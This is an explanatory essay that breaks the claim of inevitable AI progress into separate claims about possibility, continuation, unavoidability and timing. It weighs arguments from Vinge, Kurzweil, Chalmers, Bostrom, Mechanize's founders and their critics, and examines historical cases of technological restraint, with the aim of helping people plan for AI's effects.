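# Is inevitable progress in machine intelligence a sound premise for forecasting and planning?

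## What is assumed when AI progress is called inevitable

The inevitability premise is that machine intelligence will keep advancing whatever people choose to do. Planners usually meet it in claims such as "AI will do this work by 2035 whatever we decide." A ministry might hear this about translators, or a university about the programmers it is training. The premise also appears in government policy. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites a comparison of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany in which all four countries presented AI as an inevitable and disruptive force.

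The sentence about 2035 sounds like one claim. It contains four:

- The possibility claim: machines able to match or exceed human intelligence can exist and can be built. (For a single job, a machine that can do that job is enough.)
- The continuation claim: the capabilities of AI systems will in fact keep rising.
- The unavoidability claim: no realistic human choice would stop the advance, though some might delay it.
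- The timing claim: a stated capability will arrive by a stated date.

Any claim on this list can be true while the one below it is false. For example, progress can be possible and still not continue. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge pointed out in a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, that putting a kilogram into low Earth orbit still cost $5,000 to $10,000, much as it had around 1980. The price hardly changed for decades, even though cheaper launches were possible, as reusable rockets later showed.

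Progress could also continue without being unavoidable. AI systems may improve every year until 2035 because companies keep paying for better ones and no government stops them. The continuation claim would then be true, but progress might have stopped if companies had run out of money or a government had intervened. Progress could instead be unstoppable but slow, in which case only the timing claim would be false.

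Read literally, the planner's sentence claims more than unavoidability. "By 2035 whatever we decide" means that no decision could prevent the system or delay it past 2035. A licensing law that pushed its arrival from 2033 to 2038 would make the sentence false without refuting the unavoidability claim. Many people who would defend the unavoidability claim have no argument that such a delay is impossible.

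People often offer evidence for one of these claims in support of another. The human brain is good evidence that matter can be intelligent, but not that anyone will keep funding the attempt to copy it. Ten years of rising test scores bear on whether progress will continue, but they do not show that a treaty to limit it would fail. Rivalry between states may make restraint unlikely without giving any reason to forecast 2035 rather than 2060.

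### Basic concepts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a system that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, mean AI that matches or surpasses human-level intelligence "across a range of different tasks", though they say they have no very precise definition in mind. The neuroscientist Sam Harris, in the talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, describes general intelligence as an ability to think flexibly across multiple domains. AI could surpass people across a range of tasks years before it could do most intellectual work as well as they do. Two forecasters can therefore give different dates for AGI even if they expect the same systems to be built at the same times, and a forecast that doesn't define the term cannot be scored.

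Developers make today's leading systems mainly by training. A program starts with a very large set of adjustable numbers and changes them step by step until its outputs fit a body of examples or score well on practice tasks. Because developers don't program the resulting skills by hand, they find out what a system can do largely by testing it, often on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare systems. A benchmark score measures performance on those tasks, and developers need separate evidence to show whether the skill carries over to a translator's or a programmer's daily work.

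Compute is the computing resources used to train and run a system. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations. A 2023 United States executive order used 10^26 operations as a threshold for regulation. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second without a pause, would take about 116 days to reach it. Oldenburg and Papyshev object that the threshold assumes more compute means more capability and therefore more danger. Forecasters sometimes make a similar assumption when they read a chart of growing compute as a chart of growing ability.

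The last distinction is between a forecast, which is an estimate of how likely something is, and a plan, which commits someone to act and has to work tolerably well across the outcomes that might occur. If the forecast is a 30% chance of rain, carrying an umbrella is a sensible plan even though rain is unlikely. The claim that "AI will do this work by 2035 whatever we decide" confuses the two, because it presents a prediction as though it left nothing to choose. Even if the prediction were certain, the ministry would still have to decide whether to retrain its translators, keep some of them as checkers or stop hiring, and that decision depends on costs and on what the ministry wants.

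### How the premise developed

The idea of inevitable progress is older than computers. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), which Standard Ebooks reproduces, the American historian Henry Adams estimated that the world's coal output, measured as useful power, had doubled every ten years from 1840 to 1900. He tested this ratio on steamships. Anyone could hire 30,000 horsepower to cross the Atlantic in 1905, and halving that every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he considered close enough. He then extended the acceleration back through earlier centuries and forward to the year 2000, when he predicted that Americans "would know how to control unlimited power". He wrote that such a law "cannot be supposed to relax its energy to suit the convenience of man."

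So Adams claimed that progress would continue, that it was unavoidable and that it could be dated. He based all three claims mainly on coal and steam. He partly saw the weakness of this, since he chose his formula for the growth of thought because it was "simple and convenient", and he granted that if the mind grew like a vegetable, it would reach its limits.

The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the argument in 1965, in a passage quoted in Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Oldenburg and Papyshev place Good in a line of narratives of the "unavoidable", but he was certain only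 about what would follow once the machine existed. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

Vinge made the prediction without the hedge. "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own", he wrote in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He gave the name *Singularity* to the point past which the world would become unintelligible to us, and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the piece under that term. He also said that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to stay believable.

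Ten years later, in 1993, Vinge argued that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. The economic, military and even artistic advantage of each advance was so great, he wrote, that a ban would only ensure that someone else made that advance first. Vinge thus uses competitive pressure to argue that the Singularity is unavoidable if it is possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also moves from possible to unavoidable in his "completion conjecture," which covers technology in general. Vinge got his date separately, by extrapolating the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

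Vinge took the "if" in that sentence seriously. Although he was one of the best-known advocates of the view that the Singularity is unavoidable, he was never certain it was possible. He allowed that single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, which would leave the computers of 1993 as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case hardware progress would level off and nothing would ever "wake up". In the 2007 talk he sketched an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody learns to write the software, large projects collapse and demand for faster chips disappears. He still thought the Singularity was the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

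The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that technological progress follows a law. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he faults our forebears for expecting a future much like their present. He argues that technology builds on itself: "Innovation is multiplicative, not additive", he wrote in Edge's collection *What's Your Law?* (2004). In his account, when one technology levels off another takes over, so the total keeps growing exponentially. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil extends the law back to the Big Bang, puts the Singularity in the mid-2040s and calls it our "destiny". If it is destiny, human choices cannot change whether it happens.

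In a 2016 talk, Harris asks the audience to find a fault in three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that we will continue to improve our intelligent machines, and that humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. His argument does not require exponential progress. Harris says the rate of progress "doesn't matter": "We just need to keep going." He argues that only something that destroyed civilisation as we know it could permanently stop the improvement. In *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, Davey (2016) presents the three assumptions as all one needs to recognise "the inevitability of superintelligent AI".

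Harris's assumptions are not quite enough to show that machines will reach the human level. Suppose a machine scores 60 on a scale where people score 100, and it gains 15 points in the first year, then 7.5, then 3.75, with each gain half the one before. It improves every year but never passes 90. Continued progress reaches the human level only if the gains do not shrink too fast, so the rate does matter. Harris's second assumption is also itself the claim that progress will continue, and he supports it by saying that intelligence is valuable and we badly want more of it. That is a fair reason to expect people to try to improve machines. But the assumption would not help anyone planning for 2035, whose plans could be ruined by a ten-year stall that Harris would not count as an interruption.

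Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind and later head of Microsoft AI, argues from how inventions spread. In the excerpt from *The Coming Wave* that Porchlight Books published in 2024, he writes that almost every foundational technology follows a "seemingly immutable law": it gets cheaper and easier to use, and it proliferates. He concludes that containing the coming wave of AI and synthetic biology therefore appears "not possible". The law, if it holds, describes what happens to technologies after they are invented, so it is much weaker evidence that the next invention will come. Suleyman later proposes ways of containing the wave, though a review published by Air University reports that he admits they are unrealistic to implement.

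To call AI progress unavoidable is to assume that not enough of the right people could realistically choose otherwise at the same time. The usual objection is that people make AI and can decline to make it. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, told a Carnegie Council podcast that we treat AI like the weather, when it is an artifact and we have "the option of not building it". She is right that AI does not advance without human decisions, but that does not settle whether enough people could choose differently at once. A traffic jam also consists entirely of human decisions, and no driver in it can end it.

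### Certain, or only likely

Fisher and Severini classify views on AI by what people expect and how sure they are. "Transformationalists" hold that continued AI development will profoundly change society. Fisher and Severini count Vinge, Kurzweil and Suleyman as strong transformationalists, who consider this change inevitable. They count Bostrom among the weak transformationalists, who consider it likely, because he said that the outcome depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and that neither could be guaranteed in advance.

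The "skeptics" are a looser group. Weak skeptics are willing to predict technology over the long run but dispute the rate or the model. Theodore Modis, for example, fits curves that flatten where Kurzweil's keep climbing. Such curves can also be wrong. In 2005 Modis expected internet use to settle at around 72%, but in the United States it has passed 90%. Strong skeptics doubt that long-range predictions like these mean much, or think nearer questions deserve the attention. The economist Daron Acemoglu refused to look more than ten years ahead. Fisher and Severini also count the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn as strong skeptics, because they argued that non-biological intelligence is impossible. That is a different objection, and planners can often set it aside. For example, a ministry can forecast whether software will translate its documents without deciding whether the software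 understands them.

According to Fisher and Severini, three questions divide the camps. Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could we recognise it? How far ahead is it reasonable to predict technology? Will innovation outpace the bottlenecks that hold it back, keep pace with them or fall behind? These correspond roughly to the possibility, timing and continuation claims. None of them concerns whether people could stop the advance if they tried. Fisher and Severini address this only in their conclusion, where they suggest that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

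The omission is easy to make because both critics and advocates use "inevitable" loosely. Oldenburg and Papyshev call the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity, fatalistic and deterministic. Yet the institute campaigns for an international "off switch", so it must think some realistic choice could bring about a halt.

Fisher and Severini's most useful point for planners is about the burden of proof. Calling transformation likely requires good reasons for a favourable answer to each of the three questions, but calling it inevitable requires being "absolutely sure" of them all. If each favourable answer has a 90% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. To reach 99% overall, each would need a chance of about 99.7%.

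If there is a 73% chance that machine translation will replace translators, a ministry would be wise to prepare for it but keep its only translators' course open, because there is still roughly a one in four chance that it will need the graduates. Planners who call the change inevitable ignore that possibility without any new evidence against it.

Someone who has to act on the 2035 sentence should therefore first test its claims. They should check whether everything that can be built does get built, and whether competition really defeats restraint. They should also check whether the growth behind recent progress can continue, whether present methods can lead to what the forecast predicts, and how accurate earlier predicted dates have been. The claims that hold up can then go into a forecast, with their conditions stated and a probability attached. The plan comes last because it has to allow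 for the chance that the forecast is wrong.

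## Testing the claim that whatever can be built will be built

People who call AI progress unavoidable often combine the possibility claim with the general rule that whatever can be built will be built. The rule is less well supported than the possibility claim. Most of the evidence for it concerns whether an invention depends on a particular inventor, but planners need to know whether anyone will build it, and when.

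### Can machines match human intelligence?

The best evidence that machine intelligence can be built is the human brain, a physical object that already produces intelligence. But a working example does not show how hard it is to copy, as with birds, which people watched for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) built a formal argument on the example of the brain. He argues that the brain is a machine and that we will before long be able to emulate it, simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Such an emulation would be AI of at least human level. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. From each argument he concludes that there will be human-level AI "before long, absent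 defeaters".

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, and he lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war would be a defeater, and so would a worldwide decision not to build AI. Chalmers does not think that facts about AI itself can rule out such a decision. His argument therefore supports the claim that AI is possible but leaves open whether it is unavoidable.

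The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and was not impressed. In a piece for the IEET, a technology think tank, he paraphrased the clause about defeaters as "absent anything that may get in the way". That is a little unfair, because Chalmers would still be wrong if human-level AI were simply too hard for us, with no defeater involved. But the complaint has some force for someone planning for 2035, who needs to forecast defeaters such as a treaty or a loss of interest. In 2010 Chalmers himself put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

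John Searle made the best-known objection to the idea that computers can think in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols. By following the rules, the person writes replies that a Chinese speaker would find fluent, without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a program handles symbols only by their form.

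Searle's argument would rule out human-like understanding in a computer that has nothing but its program. It would not rule out capable performance, since the replies in his thought experiment are fluent. He also accepted that machines can think, writing of human beings, "We are precisely such machines". Chalmers sets the objection aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour.

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a much stronger claim. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. They reason as follows:

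- Engineers could build AGI only by emulating the human brain and nervous system in software.
- To emulate a system, they would need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
- No such model is possible for a complex system, and the brain is one.

They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and say that engineers will not "ever" match even the general cognitive performance of crows. This would rule out capable performance as well as understanding. If they are right, AGI cannot be built and there is no need to plan for it.

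William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's own university, replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that they establish only that nobody can do it with the mathematics we have now. He objects that they claim a mathematical impossibility without proving mathematically that no other kind of model could work. He also points out that the textbook they rely on for the theory of complex systems describes such systems as "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that they are incomprehensible.

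Rapaport's other, more damaging objection is that perfect emulation may not be needed. People converse and drive cars without predicting one another exactly. A machine only has to perform within the human range, by whatever means.

The step about emulation is the weak one. Landgrebe and Smith count text translation among AI's "tremendous successes", and nobody achieved it by modelling a translator's brain. They reply that such successes are narrow. But their book has a section called "Why conversation machines are doomed to fail", and people now hold long conversations with machines every day. In a second edition, they maintain that their arguments apply to large language models such as ChatGPT. They can fairly say that these systems still fall short of people in some respects, but a difference of degree does not establish the impossibility they set out to prove.

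The possibility claim is therefore a reasonable one to plan on. Chalmers registers one remaining doubt, that some nonphysical process might play a part in the brain's workings, and he sees little evidence for it. (Some researchers also argue that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, which is an objection to a method.)

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Getting from "can" to "will" requires a further premise. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, states it more carefully than most and calls it the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A technology is possible in this sense if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

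Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that even endless effort would never reach it. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though research in general continues. For example, the world might permanently ban advanced AI but keep improving medicines and batteries. It is therefore circular to cite the conjecture as proof that such a ban must fail.

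The conjecture gives no date. Bostrom pictures the possible capabilities as a large box and research as sand poured into it. Where the sand is poured determines where it piles up first, but the box fills if the pouring continues long enough. A 1,000-litre box would fill in a century at ten litres a year and in a millennium at one litre a year. The conjecture is true in both cases, and a corner far from the stream could stay empty for most of either period.

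The conjecture also doesn't specify a route. Bostrom allows that a neglected capability may arrive indirectly, or only after general advances have made the direct way easy. Believing the conjecture is therefore no particular reason to believe that today's methods lead to AGI. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not mean using it, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive. He also grants that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might not happen.

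### The argument from discovery

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, make a much stronger claim. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in the same order and in the same way, whatever anyone chooses now. This is a strong form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it.

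They begin by arguing that inventions have prerequisites. Nobody could make a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses, or light a house with electricity before they could generate it. Inventions therefore form a tree of dependencies that nobody designed.

Next, they argue that an invention follows quickly once its prerequisites are in place, often from several people at once. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same electrolytic process for smelting aluminium. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain that April. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

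Barnett and colleagues find the same pattern between societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, the two civilisations had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, a concept of zero, currency, tax officials and standing armies. They infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

Their example from AI is GPT-4, the OpenAI model trained in 2022. They infer from the chip maker Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train such a model had become available only around 2020. They conclude that people who try to steer technology can "only delay the inevitable". They make partial exceptions for nuclear power and human cloning, which they think societies could restrain because the advantages were replaceable or slow to arrive.

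The best support for this argument comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, who held that multiple discovery is normal in science and that discoveries made only once need explaining. According to Kevin Kelly's *What Technology Wants* (2010), Merton reasoned that many people drop a line of work when they hear that somebody else has finished it, so a discovery credited to one person was often being pursued by others too. His view fits a 1974 survey of 1,718 American academic scientists, in which 46% believed that others had anticipated their work once or twice, and another 16% three times or more.

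Kelly also tested whether inventions appear in the same order in different places. He and a statistician compared the sequences of 53 prehistoric inventions that had appeared independently in Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia and Australia. The correlation was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match, and it fell to 0.85 when they added the Americas.

### What the discoveries leave open

All this is good evidence that inventions rarely depend on one inventor. If Bell had fallen ill in 1876, we would still have telephones. But the evidence does not rule out that collective choices could have mattered.

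Suppose ten teams work independently, and each has a 30% chance of making the same invention within a decade. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. If one team gives up, the chance is still about 96%. If something stops all ten, it is zero. Simultaneous invention is evidence that losing one team makes little difference, but it is not evidence about the effect of losing all of them. The leading AI developers share investors, chip suppliers and governments, so a single event could slow many of them at once.

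One of Kelly's own examples illustrates this. During the Second World War, seven teams tried to harness atomic energy, largely in secret from one another. Six of them found the formula for calculating the critical mass needed for a chain reaction. Kelly concludes that the formula was inevitable at that time. Perhaps it was, given that several governments had decided to pay for the search. But what followed depended a good deal on what people did with the formula. Four of the six teams treated it as mere theory. Only two used it in their experiments, and one of those built a bomb.

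The sample is also a problem, because lists of discoveries contain only things that somebody discovered. Kelly reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton pooled such lists into 1,546 cases and counted how many had two discoverers, three, four and so on. The counts followed a Poisson curve, the pattern expected when many people each have a small, independent chance of success. Kelly takes this to mean that who found what was essentially random.

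But a Poisson distribution also gives the share of possible inventions that nobody discovers. If possible inventions have one discoverer each on average, then about 37% have exactly one, 26% have two or more, and the remaining 37% have none. With an average of three discoverers, about 5% still have none. Simonton's pattern could therefore hold even if people missed more than a third of what they could have found in the period, and no list of discoveries would reveal it. Kelly's prehistoric sequences have the same defect, because a catalogue of inventions that appeared in at least three regions leaves out whatever only one region invented. Two regions can also follow the same order thousands of years apart.

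Kelly limits his claim of inevitability to general concepts, and he says that indisputable proof would require rerunning history. He considers the electric light bulb inevitable, but not the particular design of a tungsten coil in an oval bulb. Planners often care about details this specific, such as who controls a system, what it costs and which jobs it can do.

The phrase "only delay" is the most misleading part of the claim, because the length of a delay can decide whether a plan is worthwhile. Kelly cites a biographer of Einstein who thought that somebody else would have found relativity, but not for at least ten years. Ten years is a short time for a civilisation but a long time for a training course. Suppose a student begins a five-year translation degree in 2027. If machines take over the work in 2035, she gets three years of employment from the degree. If a licensing law or a funding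 collapse delays the takeover by twenty years, she gets twenty-three. Barnett and colleagues could be entirely right about where the technology will end up, and the ministry would still not know whether to open the course.

### Drago's reply and what a determinist can answer

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* attacks the historical claim directly. The title compares the Mechanize view to John Calvin's doctrine of predestination. Both sides have an interest in the matter, since Drago's company builds AI meant to assist people instead of replacing them, and the Mechanize essay ends with a job advertisement.

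Drago's best counterexample is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the things developed by separate civilisations. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but built no carts, although the Maya had a paved road more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they lacked suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people can push a barrow themselves, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry packs. He also mentions a Greek mechanical computer of the second century BC, which had no equal in complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD, and Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost for nearly two thousand years.

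A determinist can answer these cases. Perhaps carts were not worth building on Mexico's terrain, so a prerequisite was missing, and wheels are common there today anyway. The Greek and Roman techniques were lost when copies were few and institutions were fragile, and it is hard to imagine every laboratory now forgetting how to train a neural network.

The reply about modern laboratories is good, but the others make the rule impossible to test. If "prerequisite" includes whatever made an invention worthwhile, then any invention that failed to appear must have lacked one. Allowing more time for an invention to appear has the same effect. Drago calls the position unfalsifiable for this reason. He makes the same complaint about importance, because Barnett and colleagues end up claiming only that technologies with quick, overwhelming advantages will come, and they can always say afterwards that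 an undeveloped technology lacked them. He also notes that Mexico got its carts through contact with people who already had them, which is diffusion and not a second invention.

Drago also argues that AI itself is a product of steering. Google chose to publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return. It released ChatGPT although most people inside the company did not expect it to succeed, and an investment boom followed. Determinists may well be right that others would have done these things a few years later, but that undermines the use of GPT-4 as evidence, because the compute that was "available" in 2020 existed only because customers had paid for chips. A rule that inventions quickly follow their prerequisites can date an invention only if someone can also say when the prerequisites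 will arrive, and nobody has a complete list of them for AGI.

Another objection is that Barnett and colleagues treat humanity's weak ability to coordinate as permanent. Past societies mostly could not choose a technological course together, but societies have learned to make larger collective decisions than they once could, and they may learn to make this one. The determinist can answer that restraint fails if even one builder succeeds, anywhere and at any time. That argument is serious, but it rests on rivalry and incentives, and the history of the telephone gives it no further support.

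### Larson and the missing path

In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist and entrepreneur Erik Larson defined the myth as the belief that human-level AI is inevitable and that we have already set out on the path to it. "We have not", he wrote. A review in The Wire Science notes that he disputed that true AI is inevitable, not that it is possible.

Larson's case depends on abduction, inference to a plausible explanation. A doctor who sees a rash and a fever and guesses measles is reasoning abductively. A review from the Independent Institute condenses the book to this argument: human-level intelligence requires abductive inference, no one knows how to program it, and therefore computers do not have human-level intelligence. Larson thought that systems that learn patterns from data were doing induction, and that more induction would not produce common sense.

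Later results count strongly against this argument. AI systems now routinely find faults in software, which requires them to read an error message, guess a possible cause, test the guess and try another if it fails. For an employer's purposes, that is abduction. Larson may still be right that nobody knows how to program abduction, but AI systems acquired it through training, so it does not follow that computers lack it.

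His objection to inevitability has held up better. In 2021 it was uncertain whether more training would produce such abilities, and companies spent heavily to find out. Their success is a reason to take this path more seriously than Larson did and to raise the probability that it leads to AGI, but it does not show that the experiment had to work or that the next one will.

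## Testing the claim that competition rules out restraint

The best argument that AI progress is unavoidable comes from competition. Suppose one country automates its factories, laboratories and army while its rival refuses to. If automation makes the first country much richer and better armed, the rival has to copy it, submit to it or become too weak for its refusal to matter. Companies face the same choice, and those that refuse would go bankrupt. Automation would therefore spread even if nobody liked it, because those who refused it would lose to those who adopted it.

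### How competition pushes out abstainers

The political scientist Allan Dafoe developed this argument in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He notes that scholars mostly use the term "technological determinism" to dismiss other people's claims, and he prefers to break those claims into parts. For example, technology can shape society without developing autonomously, as when cars reshaped cities but governments still chose to build the roads.

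Dafoe then proposes that technology might follow a fixed course because societies that depart from it do worse in economic and military competition. He calls this military–economic adaptationism. He thinks determinists and their critics can both be right under different conditions, the most important of which is scale. For example, rival states may have had little choice about whether to industrialise over two centuries, even if a single ministry may have plenty of choice about what to buy over five years.

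The competitive pressure to adopt a technology depends on the size and speed of the gain. If two equal economies each grow 2% a year and one adopts a technology that raises its growth to 3%, the adopter is only about 10% larger than its rival after ten years, a gap the rival can tolerate, but about 63% larger after fifty. If the technology raises growth to 10% instead, the adopter is more than twice as large within ten years.

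Even a large gain from adoption does not by itself rule out restraint. The adopter has to keep the gain to itself, since a benefit that spreads to everyone leaves nobody behind. Falling behind also has to be harmful, and it isn't always. Many countries are much poorer than the United States but still choose their own laws. Finally, at least one rival must be free to go ahead, which is not the case if an agreement or a shortage stops them all.

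Japan's history shows how restraint can end when these conditions change. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, lists a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns. Japan had little contact with foreign armies for most of that time. After American warships arrived in 1853, it rearmed within a few decades. Dafoe's mechanism explains both the long restraint and its end, but a forecast that Japan would soon rearm could have been wrong for 250 years.

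### What happened when people held back

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, is one collection of test cases. In each case, somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm that would not have fallen on them directly.

Geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet, has the largest sums at stake. One method is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws on three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, puts the possible benefit at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at $1–10 billion. Scientists proposed geoengineering in 1974 but treated research on it as taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke with this in 2006. Within two years the number of papers had risen more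 than twentyfold. Scientists and environmental groups who oppose geoengineering still hold up experiments, partly by arguing that nobody has shown it to be safe, although its safety is hard to show without experiments.

Some countries held back from nuclear power, while others, such as France, kept building plants. A table in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values what the abstainers gave up at $1–10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. It dates the resistance from 1964, when a Californian utility cancelled a plant at Bodega Bay, through Italy's 1987 referendum to Germany's 2011 decision to close its reactors. Local protests grew into national movements, and accidents strengthened them. In the United States, safety rules raised construction costs about tenfold. With fewer plants being built, the cost reductions that normally come with experience also stopped.

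Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought covid vaccines more than a month sooner. AI Impacts estimates the loss from not running them at $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. Drug companies and ethics boards held back, as they mostly have since the United States set up review boards in 1974. AI Impacts attributes this to regulators being blamed when they approve something that goes wrong but not when they block something that would have gone well.

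Human cloning has seemed feasible since Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, yet almost every country has left it alone for thirty years. The incentive is speculative, since clones of a country's most gifted citizens would take decades to grow up. The usual reasons for holding back are ethical revulsion and the danger to the children. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, finds it notable that countries converged on this restraint without explicitly coordinating. China also imprisoned a scientist for editing the genes of human babies.

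Supersonic passenger flight let airlines halve the time of an Atlantic crossing. The US Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the government banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Britain and France flew Concorde until 2003, and no airline has flown a supersonic airliner since. This is weak evidence of restraint, because Concorde burned so much fuel that it might have failed even without a ban.

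Nuclear weapons are a much harder test, because they offer security against invasion. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 states that pursued or considered nuclear weapons programmes. Most abandoned them, for reasons that included cost, treaties, domestic politics and protection by an ally. But nine states have nuclear weapons today, and no treaty has led them to disarm.

Countries have shown less restraint with biological weapons than their treaty commitments suggest. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned such weapons altogether. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran an enormous programme for about twenty years. Most other states have not developed these weapons, perhaps because germs are slow, hard to aim and dangerous to the side that uses them.

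Grace adds cases from medicine that have little to do with rivalry. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace infers that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

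These cases don't support an estimate of how often restraint succeeds. Maas's longlist has about 160 candidates, many of which he says need much more analysis, and nobody has made a matching list of technologies that people were tempted to build and did. Maas argues that restraint looks rarer than it is, because people forget weapons that nobody built. That is plausible, but it is just as easy to mistake a technology that was abandoned for other reasons for a case of restraint. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine, when poor batteries would explain it at least as well.

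### Substitutes and slow rewards

Barnett and colleagues, the determinists who founded Mechanize, reply that restraint succeeds only where a good substitute exists or the advantage comes slowly. The cases allow a rough test of this claim.

| Case | Good substitute? | Large, fast gain for the adopter? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Yes: coal, gas, hydropower | No | Some countries stopped, others kept building |
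| Supersonic airliners | Yes: ordinary jets | No | None in service since 2003 |
| Human cloning | None needed yet | No: decades away | Almost nobody has tried |
| Biological weapons | Yes: other weapons | Doubtful | Most states abstained, one major power cheated |
| Geoengineering | Partly: cutting emissions, which is slower | Fast, but shared with other countries | No government has deployed it |
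| Challenge trials | Partly: ordinary trials, which are slower | Fast, but mostly for the public | Came after the first vaccines |
| Nuclear weapons | Partly: an ally's weapons | Yes | Most programmes ended, nine states are armed |

The reply explains the first four cases well. It explains geoengineering and challenge trials less well, since the gain from those would have been both fast and very large. Restraint seems to have held in those two cases because the people who could act would not have kept the benefit. A drug company, for example, could not have charged for the value of all the lives that an earlier vaccine would have saved. According to AI Impacts, the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation is uncertainty about who stood to gain.

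That excuse is weaker for governments. In 2020 they were desperate to end their epidemics, and a country that did so a month early would have kept most of the benefit at home, but governments still didn't authorise the trials in time. A determinist can answer that one month is not an overwhelming advantage, but then the rule applies to very few technologies, and nuclear weapons become its main test.

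The nuclear record supports a weaker rule than the one determinists need. Rivalry ensured that somebody had the bomb, but it did not force everyone to adopt it, since most of the states that considered building it stopped. For AI, the weaker rule may be enough, because AI companies sell access to their models all over the world, whereas nuclear powers don't sell their warheads. If one company builds a system that can replace translators, a ministry's translators will have to compete with it even if every other company held back.

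### A checklist, applied to frontier AI

The cases suggest five questions to ask about any proposed restraint:

- Substitutes: can those who abstain get most of the benefit some other way?
- Speed of advantage: how soon would an adopter's gain hurt the abstainers, and would the adopter keep it?
- Cost of entry: how many actors could afford to build the technology?
- Detectability: would others notice a violation in time to respond?
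- Number of suppliers: does every builder depend on a few firms for something essential?

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at any given time, does badly on the first two. An army or a software company whose rival has a better system has no obvious substitute for it, although existing models could supply some of the economic benefit of better ones, because many firms have barely begun to use them. The gains also come early, since AI developers can sell each generation of models while they train the next. Maas notes that restraint was easier for technologies that needed long development, had uncertain benefits, and gave developers nothing to sell in the meantime.

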